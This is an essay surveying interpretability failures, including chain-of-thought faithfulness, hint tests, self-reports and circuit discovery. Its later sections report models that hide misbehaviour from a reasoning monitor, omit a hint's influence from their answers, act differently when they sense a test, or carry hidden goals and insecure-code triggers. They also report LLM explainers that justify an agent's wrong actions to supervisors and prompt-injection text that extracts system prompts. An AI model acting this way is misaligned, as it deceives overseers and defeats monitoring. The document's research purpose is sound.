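| A simpler model gives the right outputs for the wrong reasons | Whether researchers compared only outputs, or also the effects of changing inputs |
| A unit's label fits only one collection of text | Which collections they searched, and how often random directions show patterns in them |
| A simplified model diverges on new data | Which data they used to build it, which new data they tried, and how the results differed |
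| An automatic label misses part of a pattern | Which passages the labelling model saw, and which exceptions people have found |
| A reader answers a question that the explanation doesn't address | Which questions it answers, which it only seems to answer, and where to find those answers |
| A familiar word stands in for an unfamiliar concept | How often the word and the unit disagree, with examples of each kind of error |

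Statements like these are hardest to write when the system being explained is a language model. A bank can describe the people its advice covers by their age and savings, but nobody has a similar way to describe all the texts a label applies to. Researchers can name the collections they tested and warn that the label may fail on others. Quora questions and Wikipedia passages are both ordinary English, yet a label for unit 221 based on one would have been wrong for the other.

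## When a language model supplies the explanation

In most of the cases so far, researchers explained a system by studying it from outside. With a language model, anyone can simply ask why it gave an answer and get a reply in clear sentences, but it is hard to know what kind of statement that reply is.

### Reports, rationalisations and justifications

Suppose someone says that 17 × 6 is 102 and, when a friend asks why, replies that 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and together they make 102. Her reply is a report if she did the calculation in those steps and says so because she did. It is a rationalisation if she remembered the answer and then thought of steps that lead to it. If she only wants to show that 102 is right, her reply is a justification, and it is a good one however she got the answer.

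The wording of her reply doesn't show whether it is a report or a rationalisation. It is a report only if the process it describes helped to cause the reply. A rationalisation can still be true, if the steps she thinks of happen to be the ones she used.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often rationalise their behaviour while believing they are reporting its actual causes. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

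Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them were much like the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour with common theories about what influences people, and are right when the theory happens to fit.

Some of the shoppers' explanations may have been true but incomplete. If a pair's position made it feel softer, and a shopper chose it for that reason, then "it felt softer" is a true report that leaves out an earlier cause. Researchers now disagree about language models' explanations for much the same reason.

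### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers used a large learned dictionary of items, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, and traced which items influenced which. They found two paths that run in parallel:

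- **A rough path** estimates the size of the sum. An item for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates an item for sums near 92.
- **An exact path** works out the last digit. An item for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates an item for sums ending in 5.

One path estimates the sum at about 92, and the exact path uses a "6 plus 9" item to find that it ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. An intervention supports this account of the exact path. The same "6 plus 9" item was active when the model completed a journal citation with the year 1995, which it could work out from the volume number and the year the journal started. When the researchers replaced that item with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

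When asked how it had got 95, the model answered that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This correctly justifies the answer but poorly describes how the model computed it. The exact path does combine the last digits, but the reply leaves out the rough estimate, and the researchers found no step in which the model carried a 1.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a case where an explanation is "lossy, not false". That seems too generous, because there is no evidence that the model used the step it claimed to use. The lack of evidence isn't conclusive, however, since Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

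The same research includes a case where the model's explanation was accurate. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in the model's internal computation. Suggesting different final answers did not change the square root it calculated. The researchers then gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, it wrote a different cosine.

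### Hint tests

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers differs from an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model uses the written reasoning as input when it produces the answer. The text can therefore be part of the process as well as a description of it. But the question is also part of the input, and it can affect the answer in ways that the reasoning doesn't mention. The standard test for this goes as follows:

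1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced the model.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

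In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a subtler hint by putting the correct option in the same position in every example in the prompt. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. By 2025, developers were training models to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

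*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the developer may have updated the model. Young also scored the same responses in two ways. In the first, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any phrase associated with the hint counted as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged only the responses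 that had no such phrase.

| Hint | One model judges dependence | Phrases first, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "An expert believes this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

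The expert hint has the second-lowest rate by one measure and the highest by the other. Models apparently often mentioned the professor without treating the professor's opinion as their reason.

The third step of the test can go wrong too. If a model is unsure and switches its answer at random on a question with four options, it will land on the hinted one about a third of the time. The switch is then wrongly attributed to the hint, and the model looks less faithful than it is. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and hints that suggest a wrong answer.

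What readers learn also depends on which text they see. Many models write a long passage of reasoning and then a short answer for the user. Young searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 55.4% of 10,506 responses influenced by the hint referred to it only in the reasoning, and 0.5% only in the answer.

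Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Keywords can't show this, since a passage may mention the professor only to disagree, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn that a hint affected it.

### Whether silence about a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't mention everything that affected an answer, but what it does mention may still be accurate. They used other methods to examine responses that had failed a hint test.

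First, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had made a difference. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60% of cases for one small Llama model with one kind of hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.1 when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote under its influence raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.4. With the professor hint, they found a reliable indirect effect in all three of their small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

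This is good evidence that the reasoning often affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is a good explanation. In these cases, the hint leads the model to write arguments for C, much as a pair's position might make it feel softer, and the arguments then make C more likely. Someone who reads the arguments learns only about the second step. The arguments omit the hint, which is the most important part of why the model chose C instead of B.

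Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 in one model when k was 16. They argue that such a rise suggests incompleteness and would not occur if the model were only occasionally faithful. But the chance rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. A model that mentioned it in only 13% of responses would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, even though a user normally sees just one response.

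Their automatic judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of all the responses that mentioned the hint. They repeated the first experiment using only responses that contained none of the hint's words, and got similar results.

Even a model that acknowledges every hint may misdescribe the rest of its reasoning, as Barez and colleagues point out. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the longest side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would give 33, but the model answers 30. No hint is involved, and a careful reader can see from the text alone that something other than the written steps produced the 13.

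Many researchers rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning, and 21.7% made claims that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. In medical AI, where they added manual checks, 14 of 35 papers made such claims.

### Training models to report on themselves

Models might give better reports if developers trained them to. Training for long reasoning seems to help somewhat. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent explanations during training and had partial success, but on complex problems their models often went back to plausible explanations that did not give the real causes.

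Rewarding a model for the content of its written reasoning can also backfire. Baker and colleagues made the training reward depend partly on a monitor that read the models' reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out the behaviour the monitor was supposed to catch.

A safer approach is to reward reports that agree with evidence from inside the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features encode, which activations affected an output, and which input words mattered. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods, including activation patching. After tens of thousands of examples, the models had some success with new questions of these kinds.

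Li, Guo and colleagues also compared a model's explanations with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Wilson had done with people. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that the trained model was using information about itself, not only general knowledge of how such models work. But its reports can't be more reliable than the methods that supplied the answers it was trained on. If patching misses a backup pathway, the model will learn to leave it out too.

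In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models could report on their internal states without being trained to. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew the right answer. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In some of these cases, it reported noticing something before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own text.

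This meets the causal condition for a report better than any hint test does, because changing the internal state changed what the model said about it. The ability is still narrow and unreliable. A model that sometimes detects a concept a researcher has injected may be unable to say how it adds two numbers. In the temperature study mentioned at the start, models seemed to have no special access even to one of their own settings.

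### When a language model explains another system

Developers also use language models to explain other AI systems to the people who supervise those systems. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this with an agent that follows electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent keeps an explicit numerical estimate of demand, so the researchers could see what it had got wrong. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude-3-Opus or Gemini, all now old models, wrote one sentence to explain the agent's action.

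In the first test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps, which moved the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. The 30 explanations from this period contained no mention of anything looking wrong. At one point the true demand was 52,180 megawatts, slightly below the forecast of 52,300, but the agent received a reading of 52,780 and increased generation. GPT-4o's explanation was that this was a routine response to a small rise in demand.

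That sentence reasonably explained why the agent acted, since the agent did receive the higher reading, but it was wrong about the grid. A supervisor needs to know about both, but the researchers asked the models only why the agent acted, and told them to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. They also tried only one size of error and didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it.

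In the second test, each model had to explain 20 actions that went in the wrong direction. An action counted as wrong if demand then moved the other way and the agent's own planner had ranked an action in that direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude-3-Opus each defended 16 of the 20, and Gemini defended 19. The models cited correct numbers but presented the mistakes as, for example, caution about costs or a way to smooth out demand.

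Asking a model to explain "why the agent chose" an action implies that there was a good reason, so the prompt may have produced part of this result. Raval and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they have no proper record of how they selected the cases, all of which came from about eight days of data. The test does show that these models will readily justify an action when a supervisor needs an assessment of it.

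In the third test, the researchers hid instructions in a text field that accompanied each reading. These instructions could make all three models reveal earlier parts of their prompt, while other attacks worked on only some of the models. This is the weakest of the three results because the paper doesn't report how many times the researchers tried each attack.

Raval and colleagues describe these as failures of perception, judgement and trust, but say they have not shown the three to be independent. All three could come from a single tendency to produce a plausible story without assessing the situation. To test this, they propose making the models compare each action with the next-best one. If all three failure rates fell, the failures would probably have a common cause, and if only the rate of judgement failures fell, they would be separate. They have not yet run this experiment.

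### Why false explanations sound good

For several reasons, we should expect a language model to write fluently even when it has no information about the process it is supposed to explain. This makes its failure harder to notice than a probe's, which shows up as low accuracy.

Models probably learn to do a task and to explain it separately. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance. Ordinary training compares the model's text with other text or rewards it for a good answer, but doesn't compare an explanation with the computation that produced the answer. The model will therefore most likely give the explanation a person would give, which will be accurate whenever the model happens to work as a person would. So accurate explanations of familiar methods are weak evidence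 that a model has access to its own workings.

Barez and colleagues argue that the form of written reasoning adds to the problem, because it presents one step after another while models process information along many paths at once. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may retrieve a memorised fact and use a multiplication pattern at the same time, yet describe long division. An explanation can be faithful if it covers the paths that matter most, but a clear explanation can still leave them out.

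This is harder to correct because readers tend to prefer explanations that are confident and easy to follow. If their ratings guide the training, a model learns to give plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

### What would count as a true self-report

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning to be faithful. Each step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the text should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They call the last condition optional but then describe all four as necessary. It should be optional, because when a model reasons badly, an accurate account of its reasoning will be unsound.

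When the explanation comes after the answer, the causal condition runs in the other direction, and the process that produced the answer has to cause the explanation. Suppose researchers disabled the rough path in Claude's addition and the model reached 95 in some other way. A true report would change to match. If the explanation were still that it had carried the 1, whatever the researchers disabled, it would not be a report, even if a later model really did add that way. A report should also be more accurate than an outsider's guess from the same question and answer, and almost anyone could have guessed "carried the 1".

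None of this requires the model to be conscious or have beliefs, since temperature causes a thermometer's reading too. But a thermometer measures only temperature, while a language model can answer questions about any part of its processing. It may describe one part accurately and still be wrong about another.

Written reasoning can be useful even when it falls short of this standard. Barez and colleagues expect it to be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer, and they support using it for monitoring. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, its developers have a good reason to investigate. They learn much less when it doesn't mention cheating, because the models that Baker and colleagues trained cheated without mentioning it.

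## Whether the failures are conceptual, technical or both

A language model that falsely reports carrying the 1 and an ablation that misses a backup pathway both leave people with a wrong explanation, but the remedies differ. The following test, which is this reference's own, sorts failures by what would remove them:

- A failure is technical if more data, more computing power or a better estimator removes it while the question stays the same.
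- It is conceptual if it remains until researchers restate the question, the vocabulary or the standard of success.
- It comes from the system if a particular property of the network, such as redundancy, causes it. The same method would then have given the right answer to the same question about a network without that property.

Méloux and colleagues give an example of a purely technical failure. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In 1,000 such tests on unrelated data, about 50 would pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests removes nearly all of these false discoveries without changing the question.

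By contrast, we can't tell from any amount of data whether h₁ matters in the nine-number network until we decide whether removing it means setting it to zero or to its average. The network with two copying units is different again. Ablating A doesn't change the output because B is still there, but the same experiment would correctly show that A matters in a network without B.

### Sorting the failures

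A failure can be of more than one kind.

| Failure | Kind | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ looks essential after zero ablation and irrelevant after mean ablation | Conceptual | Say which kind of removal the question is about |
| "Donkey Kong transistors" | Conceptual | Ask what operation a part performs, not which game needs it |
| Backup heads make a disabled head look unimportant | System | Disable the backups too |
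| Scores for an input with a copy depend on how researchers fill in missing inputs | Conceptual | Choose between fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data |
| Guided Backpropagation's maps survive random weights | Technical | Use a method whose maps depend on the weights |
| Models that behave in opposite ways get equal attribution scores | Conceptual | Ask what happens if this input changes, then run the network |
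| A probe reads off h₃, which the network ignores | Conceptual and technical | Separate "readable" from "used", then intervene |
| Probes do well on a random BERT | Conceptual and technical | Ask what training added, then compare with randomised networks |
| A unit for dogs is active for a fox at dusk | Conceptual | State what determines a unit's content |
| The label for BERT's unit 221 changes with the collection of text | Technical and system | Search more collections, and accept that no single label may fit |
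| Complex alignment maps find the names algorithm in untrained models | Conceptual | Restrict what counts as carrying out an algorithm |
| An alignment map fitted to some names fails on others | Technical | Fit it to more names and test it on new ones |
| A swap activates a normally silent pathway | Conceptual | Separate how the network works from how it could work |
| Two copying units leave two smallest circuits | System | Report both pathways |
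| Analyses of GPT-2 lead to different statements | All three | Agree on the analysis choices, discard circuits that can't do the task, and report redundancy |
| A simplified bracket model diverges from the original | Technical | Test it on new arrangements |
| A model that uses race imitates COMPAS | Technical | Change only the recorded race and compare the outputs |
| "Sarcasm" stands in for a concept without a name | Conceptual and system | Introduce a new term and teach it with examples |
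| Someone calls the false answer about the watch a lie | Conceptual and technical | Say what a lie requires, then run controlled tests |
| The share of answers that acknowledge a hint depends on the scoring | Conceptual | Decide whether a mention is enough |
| Claude reports carrying the 1 | System | Train the model to give reports that match internal evidence |
| Readers take an answer from an explanation that doesn't contain it | Conceptual | Say which questions the explanation answers |

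Nine of these 22 failures are purely conceptual and five more are partly so, but the list is not a random sample of the field's mistakes, so the proportions mean little. The mixed cases are more informative because the conceptual step usually has to come first. Researchers who haven't distinguished information that is readable in a model from information the model uses have no reason to run an intervention.

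### Waiting for better methods

An optimist can point out that each failure belongs to a particular method and that researchers have already fixed several, for example by limiting the capacity of probes and adding comparisons with random networks. If this continues, better methods will eventually deal with the rest.

Méloux and colleagues reply that many of these fixes are statistical, and that researchers introduced them one case at a time. Recognising the fixes as statistical would make it easier to apply them consistently and to see what they leave out. An optimist could accept this and count good statistics as a better method.

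The conceptual failures are harder to accommodate, because a better method may only give a more precise answer to the wrong question. Even exact Shapley values for the copied inputs differ depending on the definition of "missing". Leavitt and Morcos note that some researchers who exposed flaws in saliency methods designed replacements, in which others then found significant flaws. They think this shows the importance of iteration and replication. That is fair when everyone agrees on what the methods should measure, but otherwise it is hard to tell whether the replacements are improvements.

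### Clarifying the concepts

Williams and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability needs philosophers as ongoing partners. They reason that the field's open problems depend on notions such as representation, belief and deception, and that researchers rarely use the helpful distinctions philosophers have already drawn between these notions.

Their best evidence is the recent history of research on introspection. Early studies measured only whether language models' reports about themselves were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model can infer accurate reports from what it has read about systems like itself. Binder and colleagues then tested for privileged access by asking whether a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Later, Lederman and Mahowald distinguished noticing that something has changed inside from having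 direct access to what changed. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald showed that Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts establish only that models notice a change.

Philosophy can also show that an apparent problem rests on an assumption. Sparse autoencoders divide the same activations into more or fewer items depending on the choices researchers make. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true parts, which assumes that there is one true division. Williams and colleagues question that assumption, since biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the real one.

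Their third example concerns ethics. Suppose researchers find three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A method that labelled all three "deceptive" would not show developers which ones to remove.

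A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the field needs philosophers, since Nisbett and Wilson, who compared people's accounts of themselves with outsiders' guesses in 1977, were psychologists. Williams and colleagues agree that interpretability researchers can contribute to philosophical questions, but think that doing so well takes training and that those who work alone risk reinventing what philosophers already know. The introspection research supports them insofar as the distinctions did change the experiments. But it is a single success chosen by advocates, and philosophers don't always have a settled distinction to offer. For example, they still disagree about what makes a state represent "dog" rather than "dog, or fox at dusk".

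### Making claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blame the failures on researchers who trust their intuitions without testing them. Their example is the normal distribution. In one dimension it is a bell curve with most of its mass near the centre, but in many dimensions nearly all of the mass lies in a thin shell far from the centre. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical point is about 100 standard deviations away, and hardly any are closer than 97. Large networks have thousands of units, so an intuition that works for two or three of them may be badly wrong for a whole layer.

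Pictures can make this worse by giving people a feeling of understanding. In an example from Ferenc Huszár, a unit responds to images of random noise, like television static. A program that generates the "best" image for this unit may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

They want researchers to turn such intuitions into specific hypotheses, say in advance what result would count against them, and measure the outcome instead of choosing striking examples. They also want controlled experiments with people. For example, if saliency maps explain a network's decisions, people who see the maps should become better at predicting those decisions. In one study of a network that answered questions about images, the maps did not help. In a later study, they helped only slightly.

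Testing of this kind would have prevented several failures in the table, but a claim can be falsifiable and still be about the wrong thing. "A linear probe will identify parts of speech with 90% accuracy" could easily be false, but even if it's true, it doesn't show that the network uses parts of speech. And testing whether a unit represents dogs requires first deciding whether its response to a fox counts against the claim. So Leavitt and Morcos need some of the clarification that Williams and colleagues ask for. Leavitt and Morcos's demand for falsifiable claims is also a useful check on philosophers, because a distinction that makes no difference to any possible result, such as whether h₂ "detects" or "corrects", can't help an experimenter.

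### Doing without a definition

Maya Krishnan argues against trying to clarify "interpretability". According to a summary of her argument in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the concept is neither intuitively clear nor easy to implement, and people mostly value it as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy. She concludes that they should concentrate on those goals and use whatever tools work. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem to the extent that it may prevent a model from working on new cases or make it harder for clinicians to make good decisions with machines.

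*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) also treats interpretability as a means to other goals but draws the opposite conclusion, that interpretability can help people judge whether a system is fair, private or reliable. For example, an explanation might show that a model's reasons don't match any real causal structure.

This is a good reason to keep explaining models when nobody can measure the goal directly, but Krishnan can accept it, because explanations may be among the tools she allows. The simple probes that detect when a model's trigger for writing insecure code is active are evidence for her view, since developers can use them without defining interpretability.

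Krishnan seems right that researchers can do without the general term, but they would still need the more specific ones. For example, an auditor who cares only about fairness may ask whether a loan model uses ethnicity. She then has to decide whether that includes using a neighbourhood that coincides with ethnicity.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

In 2025, researchers at two leading companies restated the aims of interpretability in nearly opposite ways. Barez and colleagues call Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind "pragmatic" and Leo Gao at OpenAI "ambitious".

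Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers can have a large effect on safety without fully understanding a model. They recommend working on proxy tasks, which are problems in current models that resemble those expected in more powerful ones. They accept any method, including one that never looks inside the model. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who didn't know the goal used different techniques to look for it. In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs of a test. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed its awareness of being tested and could then observe how it behaved, without needing a complete explanation of how the awareness worked.

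Gao wants to reverse-engineer models completely, because a partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. He proposes measuring progress against standards that start loose and become stricter. One measure is whether descriptions of a model's features are faithful and let people predict when the features are active. Another is whether circuits are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao accepts that current tools are far from reverse-engineering a model completely.

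Two other approaches concern how models are made. Some researchers, including Gao, build or train models to be easier to understand, for instance by keeping only a small share of the connections between units. This is the most direct response to failures that come from the system, although Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether it can lead to complete understanding. Biderman and colleagues want to understand training well enough to predict a model's important properties before training ends and to prevent bad behaviour from developing.

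Usefulness is an attractive standard because it allows comparison with simpler methods. Barez and colleagues report, for example, that prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that change its internals. But Méloux and colleagues warn that researchers who benchmark usefulness can still make false discoveries if they don't include a control or report their uncertainty. If a steering vector changes a model's behaviour in tests, they should check that a random vector of the same size doesn't have that effect.

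The standard is also easier to apply to current problems than to future ones. Researchers can test whether a probe catches insecure code today, but they need separate evidence to claim that success on a proxy task will carry over to a much more capable model. Gao's objection is strongest here, since success on known tasks can't show that a model has no unknown faults.

### A limit on searching for circuits

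The ambitious programme faces its own obstacle, which is that some of the most natural questions about circuits are too hard for any practical method to answer in general, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One problem they study is to find, given a network, one input and a number u, a circuit of at most u units that gives the network's output for that input.

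Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because researchers can run it. Finding one may be much harder. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

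Several obvious ways around the result also fail:

- Limiting the number of layers doesn't make the problem easy.
- No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest size as researchers like.
- Methods that only have to be right in nearly all cases, or with high probability, face the same barrier.
- Asking which units to ablate or patch to change the output leads to problems that are also hard.

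Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a candidate may require going through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one dataset fail elsewhere. It doesn't explain every such failure. For example, by testing the simplified bracket models on new arrangements, researchers easily showed that they fail, since a single counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs.

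Researchers can answer some easier questions quickly. They can find all the units that are active for one set of inputs and inactive for another by checking each unit separately. They can also test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of units from a small group, as Yavuz did with 12 units.

The most useful of the easier questions asks for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit that it is known to need. One way to find such a circuit is to remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Suppose the network with two copying units also contains an idle unit C, and X is 1:

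1. Remove A. The output is still 1.
2. Remove B. The output falls to 0.
3. Put B back. The circuit is {B, C}.

This takes at most one test per unit. But the circuit includes C, which does nothing, and removing B first would have led to {A, C} instead. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would help explain why the method's circuits contain unnecessary parts and why its performance varies so much with the task and settings.

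Faster methods continue to appear. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it considers in a model. This doesn't conflict with the proofs, because a method can quickly find a good circuit in many models without finding the smallest one in every model.

The proofs also have limits. They concern the worst case, so trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also form part of a transformer, and treat each unit separately. Adolfi and colleagues don't want the results to discourage researchers, and recommend looking for easier questions that are still useful.

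A limit that no feasible computer can pass is hard to classify, but "technical" is the better label. A computer with unlimited time could try every subset. The limit also looks conceptual because in practice researchers have to ask an easier question, but they do so only because answering the original would take too much computation. "How many units does the smallest circuit have?" already has a definite answer, whereas "Does h₁ matter?" has none until someone restates it. A technical failure can therefore be permanent, so better methods may not be enough. Clearer concepts wouldn't remove the limit either, but they could help researchers choose an easier question that still serves their purpose.

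### Whether the line is sharp

Researchers often learn what to ask from new methods, but the test assumes that a question can stay the same while methods improve. Hu and colleagues describe an example from neuroscience. Early researchers asked how the brain recognises objects, and one answer was that single cells respond to particular things, such as faces. As researchers learned to study many cells together, they divided the question into what the cells represent, how the information is organised, how it changes from one stage to the next, and how later regions use it. Research on image networks later followed a similar path.

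Interchange interventions likewise gave researchers better evidence about whether a network calculates a + b, and gave the claim that it does a more exact meaning. A critic could infer that every important technical advance is partly conceptual, which would make the distinction between technical and conceptual failures useless.

That doesn't follow, because the test applies to one failure and one question at a time. Correcting for the number of correlations solved the problem with the random BERT without changing what anyone meant by a correlation. No correction would have settled whether to use zero or mean ablation. The history does show that researchers may be unable to classify a failure until they have tried to fix it.

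Sparse autoencoders are a current example of a failure that could be technical or conceptual. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start with different random weights. More data or better training might make the features agree, which would mean the failure was technical. But Hu and colleagues cite evidence that groups of features can jointly cover the same range of activations in both autoencoders even when the individual features differ. If only the groups ever agree, the failure is conceptual, because researchers were wrong to ask which individual features the network uses.
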